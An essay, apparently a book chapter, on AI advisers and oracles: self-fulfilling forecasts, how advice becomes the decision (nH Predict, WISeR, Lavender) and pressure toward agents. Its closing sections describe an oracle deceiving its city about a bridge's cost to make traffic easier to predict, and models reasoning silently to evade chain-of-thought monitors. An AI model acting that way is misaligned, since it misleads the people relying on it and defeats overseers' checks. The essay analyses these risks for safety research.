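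The oracle's answer also depends on what people do when they don't receive one. If staff responded to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer would reflect the second's, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Hubinger and colleagues think the problem gets worse in a world with many powerful predictors, since other systems may anticipate an answer even if no person reads it. They also suggest that a predictor asked to assume people ignore it might infer that something strange has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Committing in advance to let a random draw decide whether people ignore the answer makes this less strange, but they remain generally pessimistic about the approach.

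### Reporting a set or choosing by an open rule

Two proposals from 2026 accept that people will react to an oracle's answers. Heitzig argues that the danger is in letting the system choose between several self-consistent answers, since a hidden goal could affect the choice. Heitzig does not consider the influence itself a problem, because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that the actual probability. The 80% forecast is unstable, because a slightly lower one would push the chance of success down towards 10% and a slightly higher one would push it up towards 90%. Any single answer would partly decide the company's future, so Heitzig wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities.

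Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the chance if it announces nothing. The set must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The set must contain exactly the chances that could result if readers picked out any part of it, including no part, and acted as though that were the whole answer. A theorem guarantees that there is a single smallest set meeting this requirement, and the oracle reports that set, so it has no choice to make. If the result only had to fall somewhere in the announced set, the oracle would have a choice again, because "0% to 100%" would always pass, and "10%" and "90%" would each pass too.

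In the example of a patient with a fast-growing tumor, the hospital again treats anyone without a forecast and otherwise uses the 60% cutoff. Announcing nothing leads to treatment and a 50% chance of survival. Announcing 50%, 30%, or both numbers together leads to no treatment and a 30% chance. The smallest set that meets the condition is therefore {30%, 50%}. This set is more informative than either number alone, because the hospital can see from the gap that its response to the forecast affects the patient's survival. But if the hospital still follows its rule, only 30% of these patients survive.

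The smallest set can also leave out answers that would come true. In the startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle says nothing. The set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%, and omits both 80% and 90%. Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that includes every self-consistent number. For the startup it gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much.

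Bengio and colleagues keep the single number and put the choice in the open. Their predictor only estimates probabilities. Separate software, which they call the scaffold, decides what to release. It treats the release as an intervention, using Pearl's "do" notation, and looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y given x, do(release q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate of the chance of y given the facts x. In other words, the predictor must still agree with the number after accounting for the effect of releasing it. If several numbers qualify, the scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the number with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none qualifies, it can release the one that comes closest.

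Suppose the hospital's cutoff were 40%. For a fast-growing tumor, a forecast of 50% would lead to treatment and 50% survival, while a forecast of 30% would lead to no treatment and 30% survival. Both forecasts are self-consistent, and a scaffold that counted death as a harm would release 50%. Heitzig's smallest set would also be {50%} if the hospital treated patients who had no forecast. If it did not treat them, the smallest set would be {30%}, and 20 more patients in every 100 would die than with a forecast of 50%. The set-valued rule is designed to ignore whether an outcome is good, because any preference among outcomes would give a hidden goal a way to influence the forecast.

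With the 60% cutoff, 30% is the only self-consistent forecast, so the scaffold has no alternative to select. But the design by Bengio and colleagues has another safeguard, which compares the log-odds of a specified harm if the scaffold releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. If the scaffold withholds the forecast, the patient is treated and has a 50% chance of death, or log-odds of 0. If it releases the forecast, the patient goes untreated and has a 70% chance of death, or log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the designers set the permitted increase in log-odds below 0.85, the scaffold withholds the forecast and the patient gets radiotherapy.

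Of the designs considered here, this is the only one that would prevent the extra deaths without the hospital changing its rule or its question. The designers would have to count the death of an individual patient as a harm, although most of the harms that Bengio and colleagues discuss are on a much larger scale. The predictor would need information about the hospital's cutoff and about how patients fare without radiotherapy, which a hospital that treated everyone would not have in its records. The safeguard also depends on withholding an answer being the cautious option, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It is not the cautious option on a ward where a doctor comes only if the system gives a warning.

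An open rule also gives power to whoever writes it. Few people would object to a scaffold that prefers the forecast under which more patients live. But a scaffold that chose between two self-consistent election forecasts would help decide the winner, and an audit would only reveal that influence, not remove it. Heitzig sees the set-valued rule as a possible addition to the design by Bengio and colleagues because it could replace this kind of judgment with a fixed procedure. Their scaffold, however, releases a single number rather than a set.

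Both proposals are still theoretical and depend on predicting how people would react to answers nobody has announced. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because each real case shows the reaction to only one answer.

### Why accuracy monitoring cannot replace outcome trials

The first hospital's administrators could discover their mistake by counting survivors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers get the model, the rest do not, and researchers compare the two groups' patients. With the invented numbers, 50% of patients would survive where doctors used the model and 60% where they did not, so the trial would reveal the harm even though the AUC was higher where doctors used the model. Randomising by doctor rather than by patient also makes it less likely that forecasts for some patients will influence how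 the same doctor treats others.

Comparing survival before and after the hospital adopts the model would be cheaper but less reliable. If a new drug raised survival by ten percentage points in the same year, the gain would exactly offset the harm and hide it.

A test that hides the scores from doctors, like Mass General Brigham's test of the sepsis model, resembles the cases in which a counterfactual oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it. It measures how accurate the scores are when nobody acts on them, which is valuable before a launch, but it cannot show what doctors will do with the scores or whether patients will benefit.

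Accuracy monitoring is still useful after launch because it can detect a broken data feed or a change in the mix of patients. Staff should also investigate any loss of calibration. But a sepsis alarm that saves lives can lose calibration just as a harmful radiotherapy rule does, so staff cannot use the monitoring to decide whether to keep the software. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize US and European drug and device regulators for focusing mostly on predictive performance in their plans for monitoring AI tools after approval.

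Trials are expensive, especially when effects are small. A standard calculation, assuming an 80% chance of detecting the effect, gives about 400 patients in each group for a fall in survival from 60% to 50%, and about 38,000 for a fall from 60% to 59%. Randomising by doctor requires even more. A hospital that cannot run a trial could at least track patients' outcomes and changes in treatment alongside the accuracy of the predictions.

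Self-fulfilling predictions can distort a trial too. If doctors in a coma trial know which treatment a patient received, they might withdraw care sooner from patients in one group, and the resulting deaths would count against that treatment. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial in cardiac arrest patients, requires the prognosis to come from a doctor who does not know the patient's treatment. This doctor does not recommend whether to withdraw care, and makes the prognosis no earlier than 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. Before then, staff may not withdraw care just because they expect a poor outcome. These rules make the comparison between treatments fairer, but they cannot show whether the prognosis was right for a patient who dies after care is withdrawn.

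A trial's result applies to the model together with the way people use it. If the first hospital treated every patient with a forecast above 40%, all 200 would get radiotherapy and 120 would survive. Raising the cutoff to 60% leads to 20 more deaths even though the model is the same, so a trial of the lower cutoff would provide little evidence about the safety of the higher one.

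## When advice becomes the decision

The software in the tumor example only displayed a survival forecast. The hospital's cutoff turned that forecast into a decision about radiotherapy, even if a doctor signed every order.

A person has formal authority over a decision if their approval makes it official, and effective authority if their judgment settles the outcome. When a judge signs whatever a clerk drafts, the judge has formal authority but the clerk has effective authority. The case for confining AI to answering questions depends on people keeping effective authority over what it recommends, because people who approve recommendations without checking them won't catch errors.

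Effective authority comes in degrees. Suppose an insurer's software advises staff on whether to pay for treatments. Its influence on denials is

P(denial given do(advise denial)) − P(denial given do(advise approval))

The software's influence is the share of requests staff deny when it advises denial, minus the share they deny among the same kinds of requests when it advises approval. If those shares are 95% and 5%, its influence is 0.9. An influence of 0 means that staff ignore the software, and 1 means that they always follow it. Measuring influence requires changing the advice while keeping the cases the same, because staff who agree with the software might have made the same decisions without it.

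### How rules give software authority

An organization can increase this influence without changing the software. The simplest way is to have scores above a set threshold trigger an action, as the health-cost software's users did when they automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile. After that, staff have to make a case only if they disagree with the software.

Time limits have a similar effect. If a reviewer gets 160 files in an eight-hour day and a proper check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer can check only 32 of them properly. The software's advice will settle most of the other 128, however skilled the reviewer is.

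Quotas and liability work through the reviewer's own interests. Let q be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the advice is wrong. Let F be the personal cost of following wrong advice, and O the personal cost of overruling right advice. A reviewer who considers only these costs will overrule the advice when qF > (1 − q)O, which means when

q > O / (O + F)

If O and F are equal, the reviewer overrules any advice that is probably wrong. If a manager questions every departure from the software, so that O is nine times F, the reviewer needs to be more than 90% sure the advice is wrong before overruling it. Liability for harm to patients raises F, so the reviewer can overrule with less certainty.

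Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* tested whether stating who is responsible for a diagnosis affects how doctors use advice. In the experiment, 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied what physicians were told about how they and the AI's developers shared responsibility. With no statement, 59.2% of final diagnoses were correct. A "full responsibility" statement made almost no difference. Physicians told that responsibility was equal got 49.6% right, though that difference could be due to chance. A "dynamic" arrangement, with reminders when the physician and AI disagreed, raised accuracy to 71.7%.

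Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them faced a real lawsuit. The groups also saw different prompts before confirming their answers, so the gain may have come from a well-timed nudge to think again rather than from the division of responsibility. Still, all the physicians had the same AI adviser, and how they used its advice depended on the conditions they worked under.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

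The US health insurer UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older people. Its nH Predict software projects how long patients will stay in rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two deceased members sued. They allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions and that the company used it to wrongfully deny care, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

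InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarizes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which contains the most specific claim about how much authority the algorithm had in practice. Internal documents reportedly show that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide.

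For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to every patient, it left employees almost no room for judgment. If it applied to each employee's average, an employee could give one patient five extra days only by cutting a total of five days from others' stays. Either way, a tool described as a guide could have determined most outcomes, though employees may often have missed the goal.

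No court had ruled on these allegations by August 2026. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that the order lets the plaintiffs investigate whether the company designed the tool to replace physicians' judgment. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense a year after the deadline, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) shows. The most useful documents would be records of how often employees departed from the projection and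 what happened to those who did.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the government-run version, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. On January 1, 2026, it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and risk not being paid. Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests.

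*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026, BBC Science Focus) describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition. Medicare refused three times to cover a steroid injection, although his doctors sent more documentation. After the third refusal, Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives a different account. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. Approvals need no such review, and CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. If the company in Washington followed the rule, a clinician confirmed each of Magnuson's refusals, but we still wouldn't know how much the clinician relied on the software.

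In the Medicare pilot, Medicare's regular contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the technology company's determination. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The government department in charge replied that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers, which is true but does not address who decides. GAO also wrote that the effect on coverage decisions was still unclear.

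GAO's finding is about the companies as a whole. Within each one, either the software or the clinician might effectively make the decision, and the public evidence conflicts. An unnamed engineer at one of the companies told Think Global Health that the AI works much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final determinations. The second claim comes from a single person and is hard to reconcile with GAO's account or CMS's own. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the AI makes the companies' decisions.

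The companies' pay could also influence their clinicians. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a denial stands. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against unjustified denials:

- A company gets nothing for a denial that a patient or doctor overturns.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense.
- Audits feed into a quality score that affects pay, and CMS can remove a company from the pilot.

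EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. Whether that deters unjustified denials can depend on how many a company makes. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands, and makes $90,000 from 900 justified denials. If it adds 200 unjustified denials and patients overturn 60, the remaining 1,040 earn $104,000. After a 10% cut, the company keeps $93,600, which is $3,600 more than before. If it adds only 100 and patients overturn 30, it keeps $87,300 after the cut, which is $2,700 less than before. Because the penalty applies to all of a company's payments, it deters a few unjustified denials better than many. The costs of resubmissions and the threat of removal might deter the rest.

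The records also show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the company in Washington, denied more than it approved. EFF, which opposes the government in court, reads these figures as support for reports of unusually high denial rates. High rates could also mean the pilot is finding the waste it was meant to find. But in March, CMS itself told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance, as Hanson reports in Newsweek in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

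The evidence of delay is stronger. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to answer within three days. According to a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had once taken about two weeks from start to finish. Doctors told CMS of patients crying in pain while they waited. Hanson notes that the agency's letters to the companies do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. Two of the companies blamed the rushed start, and one of them said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review.

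Because of the rush, Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, planned to approve requests by default, without reviewing them. About a month before the fixed launch date, it told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

+972 Magazine (April 2024) reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. It cited six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. The report alleged that Lavender was central to the bombing early in the war and that personnel treated its output as if it were a human decision.

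According to one source cited by The Conversation, the officer checking AI-generated targets would spend 20 seconds on each and served only as a "rubber stamp". An intelligence officer had earlier told Middle East Eye that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all".

The Israeli military rejects this description. "The IDF does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives," it said in a statement quoted in International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. In another reply, reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international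 law.

These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but both could be accurate about the human check, because the military described what analysts must do and the officer described what one analyst did. Even if a rule requiring independent examination gives the analyst formal authority, an analyst who takes 20 seconds has probably left effective authority to whatever produced the name. Calling Lavender a "database" doesn't rule this out, because a database that combines sources can still lead an analyst to a particular person.

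A careful check would have been difficult at the reported scale. One analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 37,000 hours at an hour each. One officer's habits are weak evidence about a whole army, though, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Opinio Juris observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, but claims about how much that technology decided remain allegations.

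### A scale of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for how much authority a medical AI system has. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | On the imaginary ward |
|---|---|
| A0: informational support | The screen shows a patient's blood pressure over the past day |
| A1: advisory decision support | The screen advises the nurse to call a doctor |
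| A2: human-confirmed execution | The software drafts an order for antibiotics, and a doctor confirms it |
| A3: bounded delegated action | The software orders a blood test by itself when a patient meets set conditions |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | The software manages treatment for days and changes the plan as results come in |

The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the system prepares actions that are ready to carry out, but a person must authorize each one. At A3, it acts without anyone authorizing the particular case at the time. A level applies to one task in one workflow, so the same product can be at A1 for one job and A3 for another.

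The scale depends mainly on who can carry out an action and whether a person authorizes it. Liu and Liu describe the system's influence on the decision separately, so a system can stay at A1 while its influence rises from 0.1 to 0.9. But at A2 they require authorization to be informed as well as explicit. A clinician who confirms an order without reading the file has not given informed authorization, and the system then works much like one at A3.

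Liu and Liu wrote the scale for clinical care. Applying it to insurance and war takes some interpretation, so the levels below are debatable, especially those in the last column.

| Task | By the operator's account | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict: projecting a stay | A1, a guide for staff | A1 in form, close to A3 in effect |
| WISeR: denying a request | A2, with a clinician confirming each denial | Close to A3, if clinicians confirm without a real review |
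| WISeR: approving a request automatically | A3 | A3 |
| Lavender: marking a person | A0, a database | A1 in form, close to A3 in effect |

WISeR's automatic approvals are the only task here that is clearly delegated action, and they are the least controversial. A mistaken approval costs Medicare money and may expose a patient to a useless procedure. CMS requires a human for denials, which can leave someone in pain if they are mistaken. In all the disputed tasks, a person still formally makes the decision, so the dispute is over what that person actually does.

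### Why advisers tend to become agents

So far the software has stayed the same while people gave it more authority. Developers can also build systems that act directly, and people interested in AI safety have argued for years about whether developers will be able to resist building them.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out, from a "tool AI", which only displays the action it has worked out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a good route and leaves the driving to the user, who can ignore the route or ask for another. Karnofsky argued that even very advanced AI could work this way, and that people could then examine a plan before anyone acted on it.

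The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) with two arguments. The first is economic. Having a person read and approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will outcompete one that does not. In a market where prices change in fractions of a second, advice that waits for human approval is nearly worthless.

Branwen's second argument is that agents are better even at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or which calculation to continue will learn more than one that passively receives data. A chatbot that asks a patient for a blood sugar reading already does this on a small scale. On this view, a developer who only wants a better adviser still has a reason to build something more like an agent.

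Falling costs strengthen the economic argument. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. If an AI assessment costs $1 today and a human check stays at $10, then after three years at that rate the assessment will cost less than two cents, and the human check's share of the total cost will have risen from 91% to 99.8%. Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks still requiring humans could become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

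Consumer products moved the same way in 2026, as companies began selling personal agents that can send email and make purchases through a user's accounts. Someone who asks a chatbot for the cheapest train ticket still has to buy it, but an agent can buy it for them. An agent that asks before each purchase is at A2, and it moves to A3 if the user tires of answering and turns the question off.

Both of Branwen's arguments suggest there will be pressure to let systems decide, but not that this will happen in every case. The pressure is strongest when decisions are frequent, speed is valuable and mistakes are easy to undo. It is much weaker in cancer care, where treatment lasts for months and ten minutes of a specialist's time adds little to the cost. Removing some human checks may also improve accuracy, since a reviewer with poor judgment can add more errors than they remove.

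### What has kept systems advisory

Medicine has largely resisted the pressure so far. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) reports that hospitals tend to give AI a purely supportive role and leave all clinical decisions to clinicians. The paper argues for letting AI handle some cases alone, so this description is unlikely to be wishful thinking. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* likewise finds that humans still substantially supervise current systems, including the more agent-like ones, although it predicts wider delegation in the medium to long term.

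The law gives both developers and clinicians reasons to keep a professional in charge. The US exemption for decision-support software doesn't cover software that replaces the professional's judgment, so developers have an incentive to avoid building it. Liu and Wu note that current arrangements often place most of the liability on the individual clinician, who therefore has good reason to be wary of letting software act unchecked. This protection could weaken as software improves. If courts began to treat ignoring an accurate system as negligence, fear of lawsuits would instead push doctors to follow its advice.

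Professional duty, alongside the law, makes a lawyer responsible for filing an invented case, whatever software produced it, so the software remains an adviser even when the lawyer fails to check its output. Legislators can also intervene. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have barred federal spending on the WISeR pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

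So advisers do not inevitably become agents, and Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, with A1 or A2 sometimes the right place to stop. But most of these restraints protect formal authority. A clinician can satisfy a rule requiring review of each denial by reading the file for an hour or by glancing at it for 20 seconds. CMS's audits check whether determinations match Medicare's coverage criteria, not who made them. To find out who did, an auditor could plant known errors in the recommendations, as a hospital might when training its staff.

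## Whether the lessons carry over to more advanced AI

The software in these cases was far weaker than the oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind. Any lesson about a powerful oracle rests on an argument by analogy:

1. Deployed advisers have given harmful advice without having goals of their own.
2. The harm came from causes such as a badly specified question, missing data, a restricted exchange, overtrust, and predictions that changed the outcome.
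3. Confinement takes away an AI's power to act directly but leaves these causes in place.
4. So confinement alone does not make an AI's answers safe.

The first premise holds most clearly for the simplest software. The Epic sepsis model and the health-cost software are statistical formulas that contain nothing that could count as a goal. Chatbots are a harder case, because developers train them partly on which answers users like. Bengio and colleagues cite chatbots that flatter their users as a present-day example of misalignment, which means that an AI's outputs steer decisions away from what its developers and users intend. If they are right, some bad advice from chatbots is an early form of the problem that worries AI safety researchers, rather than evidence of a separate one. The premise still holds if the chatbot cases are excluded, but there is less evidence for it.

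The evidence for the second premise is better on causes than on injuries. When experimenters changed a label, an answer format or a suggestion, the error rate changed too. There are few documented injuries from advice alone. Nobody has a record of ChatGPT's answers in the bromide poisoning, and the Patriot software did more than give advice.

If anything, the third premise overrates confinement. Cutting a system off from the world makes its information go out of date, and limiting it to a short list of answers can prevent it from requesting a missing fact.

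Each lesson carries over to a much stronger system only if its cause would work the same way there. Confinement can still be worth having, since an oracle without email access cannot send fraudulent emails.

### Would a more capable system stop making these mistakes?

One objection is that weak software makes errors that strong software would not. Forecasting provides good evidence for this because it is close to what an oracle would do. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

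The last gap is so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). That does not prove the teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But the change within about a year is large. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville judged them close.

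A forecasting contest removes several difficulties that advisers face at work. Someone has already decided exactly what each question means and how to settle it, and the outcome later shows who was right. The results are therefore strong evidence of progress on failures that better answers would prevent, but weak evidence about other failures.

High average accuracy can also hide unreliable answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across the repeats and variants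 of a family, their average fell to 85.8%, so they failed on about one family in seven. These five models solved every family when allowed four tries, so they had the ability to answer correctly.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model on a panel of five had got it wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an oracle that reads only text would avoid those. The 12 models that the researchers compared were consistent on between 18.6% and 92.4% of families, so better models may close much of the gap.

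The exam is also relevant to overtrust. Its designers chose questions because failing them would look absurd given the model's other abilities. Someone who has seen a system prove theorems has little reason to expect it to miscount mugs, and probably won't check the count.

Greater capability would affect the main causes of failed advice very differently.

| Cause | What capability can improve | What can remain |
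|---|---|---|
| Badly specified question | Working out what the user needs to know | Training that rewards an answer to the question as set |
| Gaps in the data | Inferring facts or finding them | Facts that no available record contains |
| Form of the exchange | Asking good questions and explaining clearly | Rules that forbid questions or long answers |
| Overtrust | Making fewer errors | Readers who rarely catch the errors that are left |
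| Predictions that alter outcomes | Foreseeing how people will react | A choice between several forecasts that would all come true |

As AI becomes more advanced, gaps in its data should shrink more than other causes of failure. The worst known recommendation from Watson for Oncology contradicted a public warning, and a system with that warning in its data could have applied it. But even a more intelligent system cannot work out a new voting deadline if officials changed it after the system's last update.

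The form of the exchange should also improve with more advanced AI if operators allow it, and the AI should handle badly specified questions better if its designers reward the intended answer.

Greater capability could make the last cause worse. Depositors would ignore a forecast of a bank's failure from a system with a poor record, but might rush to withdraw their money if the system were nearly always right. The better an oracle's reputation, the more its forecasts can change what they predict. So the objection holds for many of the individual errors made by deployed systems, but it doesn't refute the claim that confinement leaves the causes of those errors in place.

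### Deception and the reward for long-run accuracy

Many AI safety researchers would object that the analogy misses the main danger. They fear an oracle that understands its situation and shapes its answers to bring about a particular outcome, which no sepsis alarm has done. They are right about this difference, so the deployed cases are no evidence either way about whether a capable oracle would deceive people.

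Rewarding such an oracle for accuracy over a long period could be enough to give it an incentive to make the world more predictable, even if it were not hostile. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this incentive.

Suppose a city asks an oracle every day how likely its main road is to jam. The city is also considering building a bridge. With the bridge, the road would jam on a random half of all days, so the best forecast would be 50%, with an average squared-error penalty of 0.25. Without the bridge, it would jam on 90% of days, so the best forecast would be 90%, with an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Now the city asks how likely the bridge is to go over budget. The honest answer is 10%, but the oracle answers 60% and the city drops the plan.

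If someone could score that answer, the lie would add (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 to the oracle's expected penalty once. But it would lower the penalty on every daily forecast by 0.16, which would outweigh the 0.25 within two days and add up to about 58 over a year. In practice, nobody could score the answer, because the city would never build the bridge and find out whether it went over budget. The city would see only that the oracle's forecasts were very accurate and that the road jammed nearly every day.

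An oracle that maximizes only the reward for its next answer has no incentive to tell this lie. The incentive appears when the oracle maximizes reward over many answers and can predict how people will react.

Bengio and colleagues point out that choosing between versions of a system by their errors after deployment creates the same pressure in a less obvious way. Suppose a company tries two versions of the traffic oracle in two similar cities. One version is unbiased, and the other exaggerates the cost of bridges because of an ordinary bug. The second city cancels its bridge, the second version ends the year with the lower error, and the company keeps that version. The selection favors the harmful version even though nobody lied or planned anything. The radiotherapy rule similarly caused deaths while improving the model's AUC.

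Deliberate deception would be harder to catch than ordinary errors. Testing operators with planted errors would give little reassurance, because a deceptive oracle could choose errors they were likely to miss. But the operators of a powerful oracle would presumably be more suspicious than a Patriot crew trained to trust its system, and they might have much more time. Checks have failed in hospitals and courts, which is a reason to doubt that these operators would do better, but those failures do not show how well a prepared team would do.

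Keepers could also look for deception in the oracle's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers commonly have one model read another's reasoning and review its actions, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This monitoring works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

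That condition is getting weaker. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are declining, some faster than the researchers had expected. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best among the models tested.

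Ordinary progress in AI seems to be one reason models may become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that learn to predict text better in their initial training also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

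Written reasoning is one of the few things that could help overseers tell an AI's honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Reasoning silently is not evidence of deceit, though, any more than mental arithmetic is. AISI is mostly concerned with agents, but the mathematics test asks only for answers, so its result applies directly to AI that only answers questions.

### Failures are easier to see than benefits

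Newspapers report on the lawyer who cites an invented case, but not on the lawyers whose research went well. The argument by analogy is only that advisers without goals can fail and that certain causes explain how. A few well-understood cases can support this, so the selective reporting matters less than it may seem.

Whether people would be better off without the advice is a separate question. Researchers would have to answer it using cases they chose before knowing the results. The table below gives invented figures for 10,000 decisions.

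| | Right with advice | Wrong with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 8,700 | 300 |
| Wrong unaided | 700 | 300 |

The advice reduces wrong decisions from 1,000 to 600, so most organisations would want it. A reporter who collected all 600 might blame the software for every one, although 300 would have happened anyway. The reporter would also never hear of the 700 it prevented. But the advice made 300 people worse off, and the human check failed in each of those cases.

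Researchers who randomly give the software to some people and not to others learn only the totals, 1,000 and 600. To fill in the four cells, they need to ask the same person before and after the advice, as Chanda and colleagues did with CORA. Advice helped those physicians but not the chatbot users in the Oxford trial, so one good result for trained professionals is a poor guide to how the public will fare.

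Selection also works in the opposite direction, because failures like the bias in the health-cost software or a wrong prognosis that leads doctors to withdraw care can go unnoticed. The public record probably overrepresents strange, memorable errors relative to those that look like normal operation.

Even a very favorable comparison would not rule out rare disasters. If 10,000 decisions include no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million decisions without a catastrophe, all under conditions like those in which the system will be used. A good record is therefore not enough when a catastrophe must not happen even once, and designers also need an argument about what kind of system their training will produce.

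### The safety argument for Scientist AI

The most developed argument of this kind concerns Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a tool for scientists, a check on the actions of AI agents, and a safer way to do research on superintelligence. They claimed that it would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, whereas current systems seem to become more prone to deception. Their reason was that its training has a single best solution, the posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a fixed body of evidence and a set of starting assumptions.

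The safety argument depends on never rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers, a rule later called consequence-invariant training. Designers also may not choose between partly trained versions based on what happened after people used them, which would rule out the traffic company's test. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of answers.

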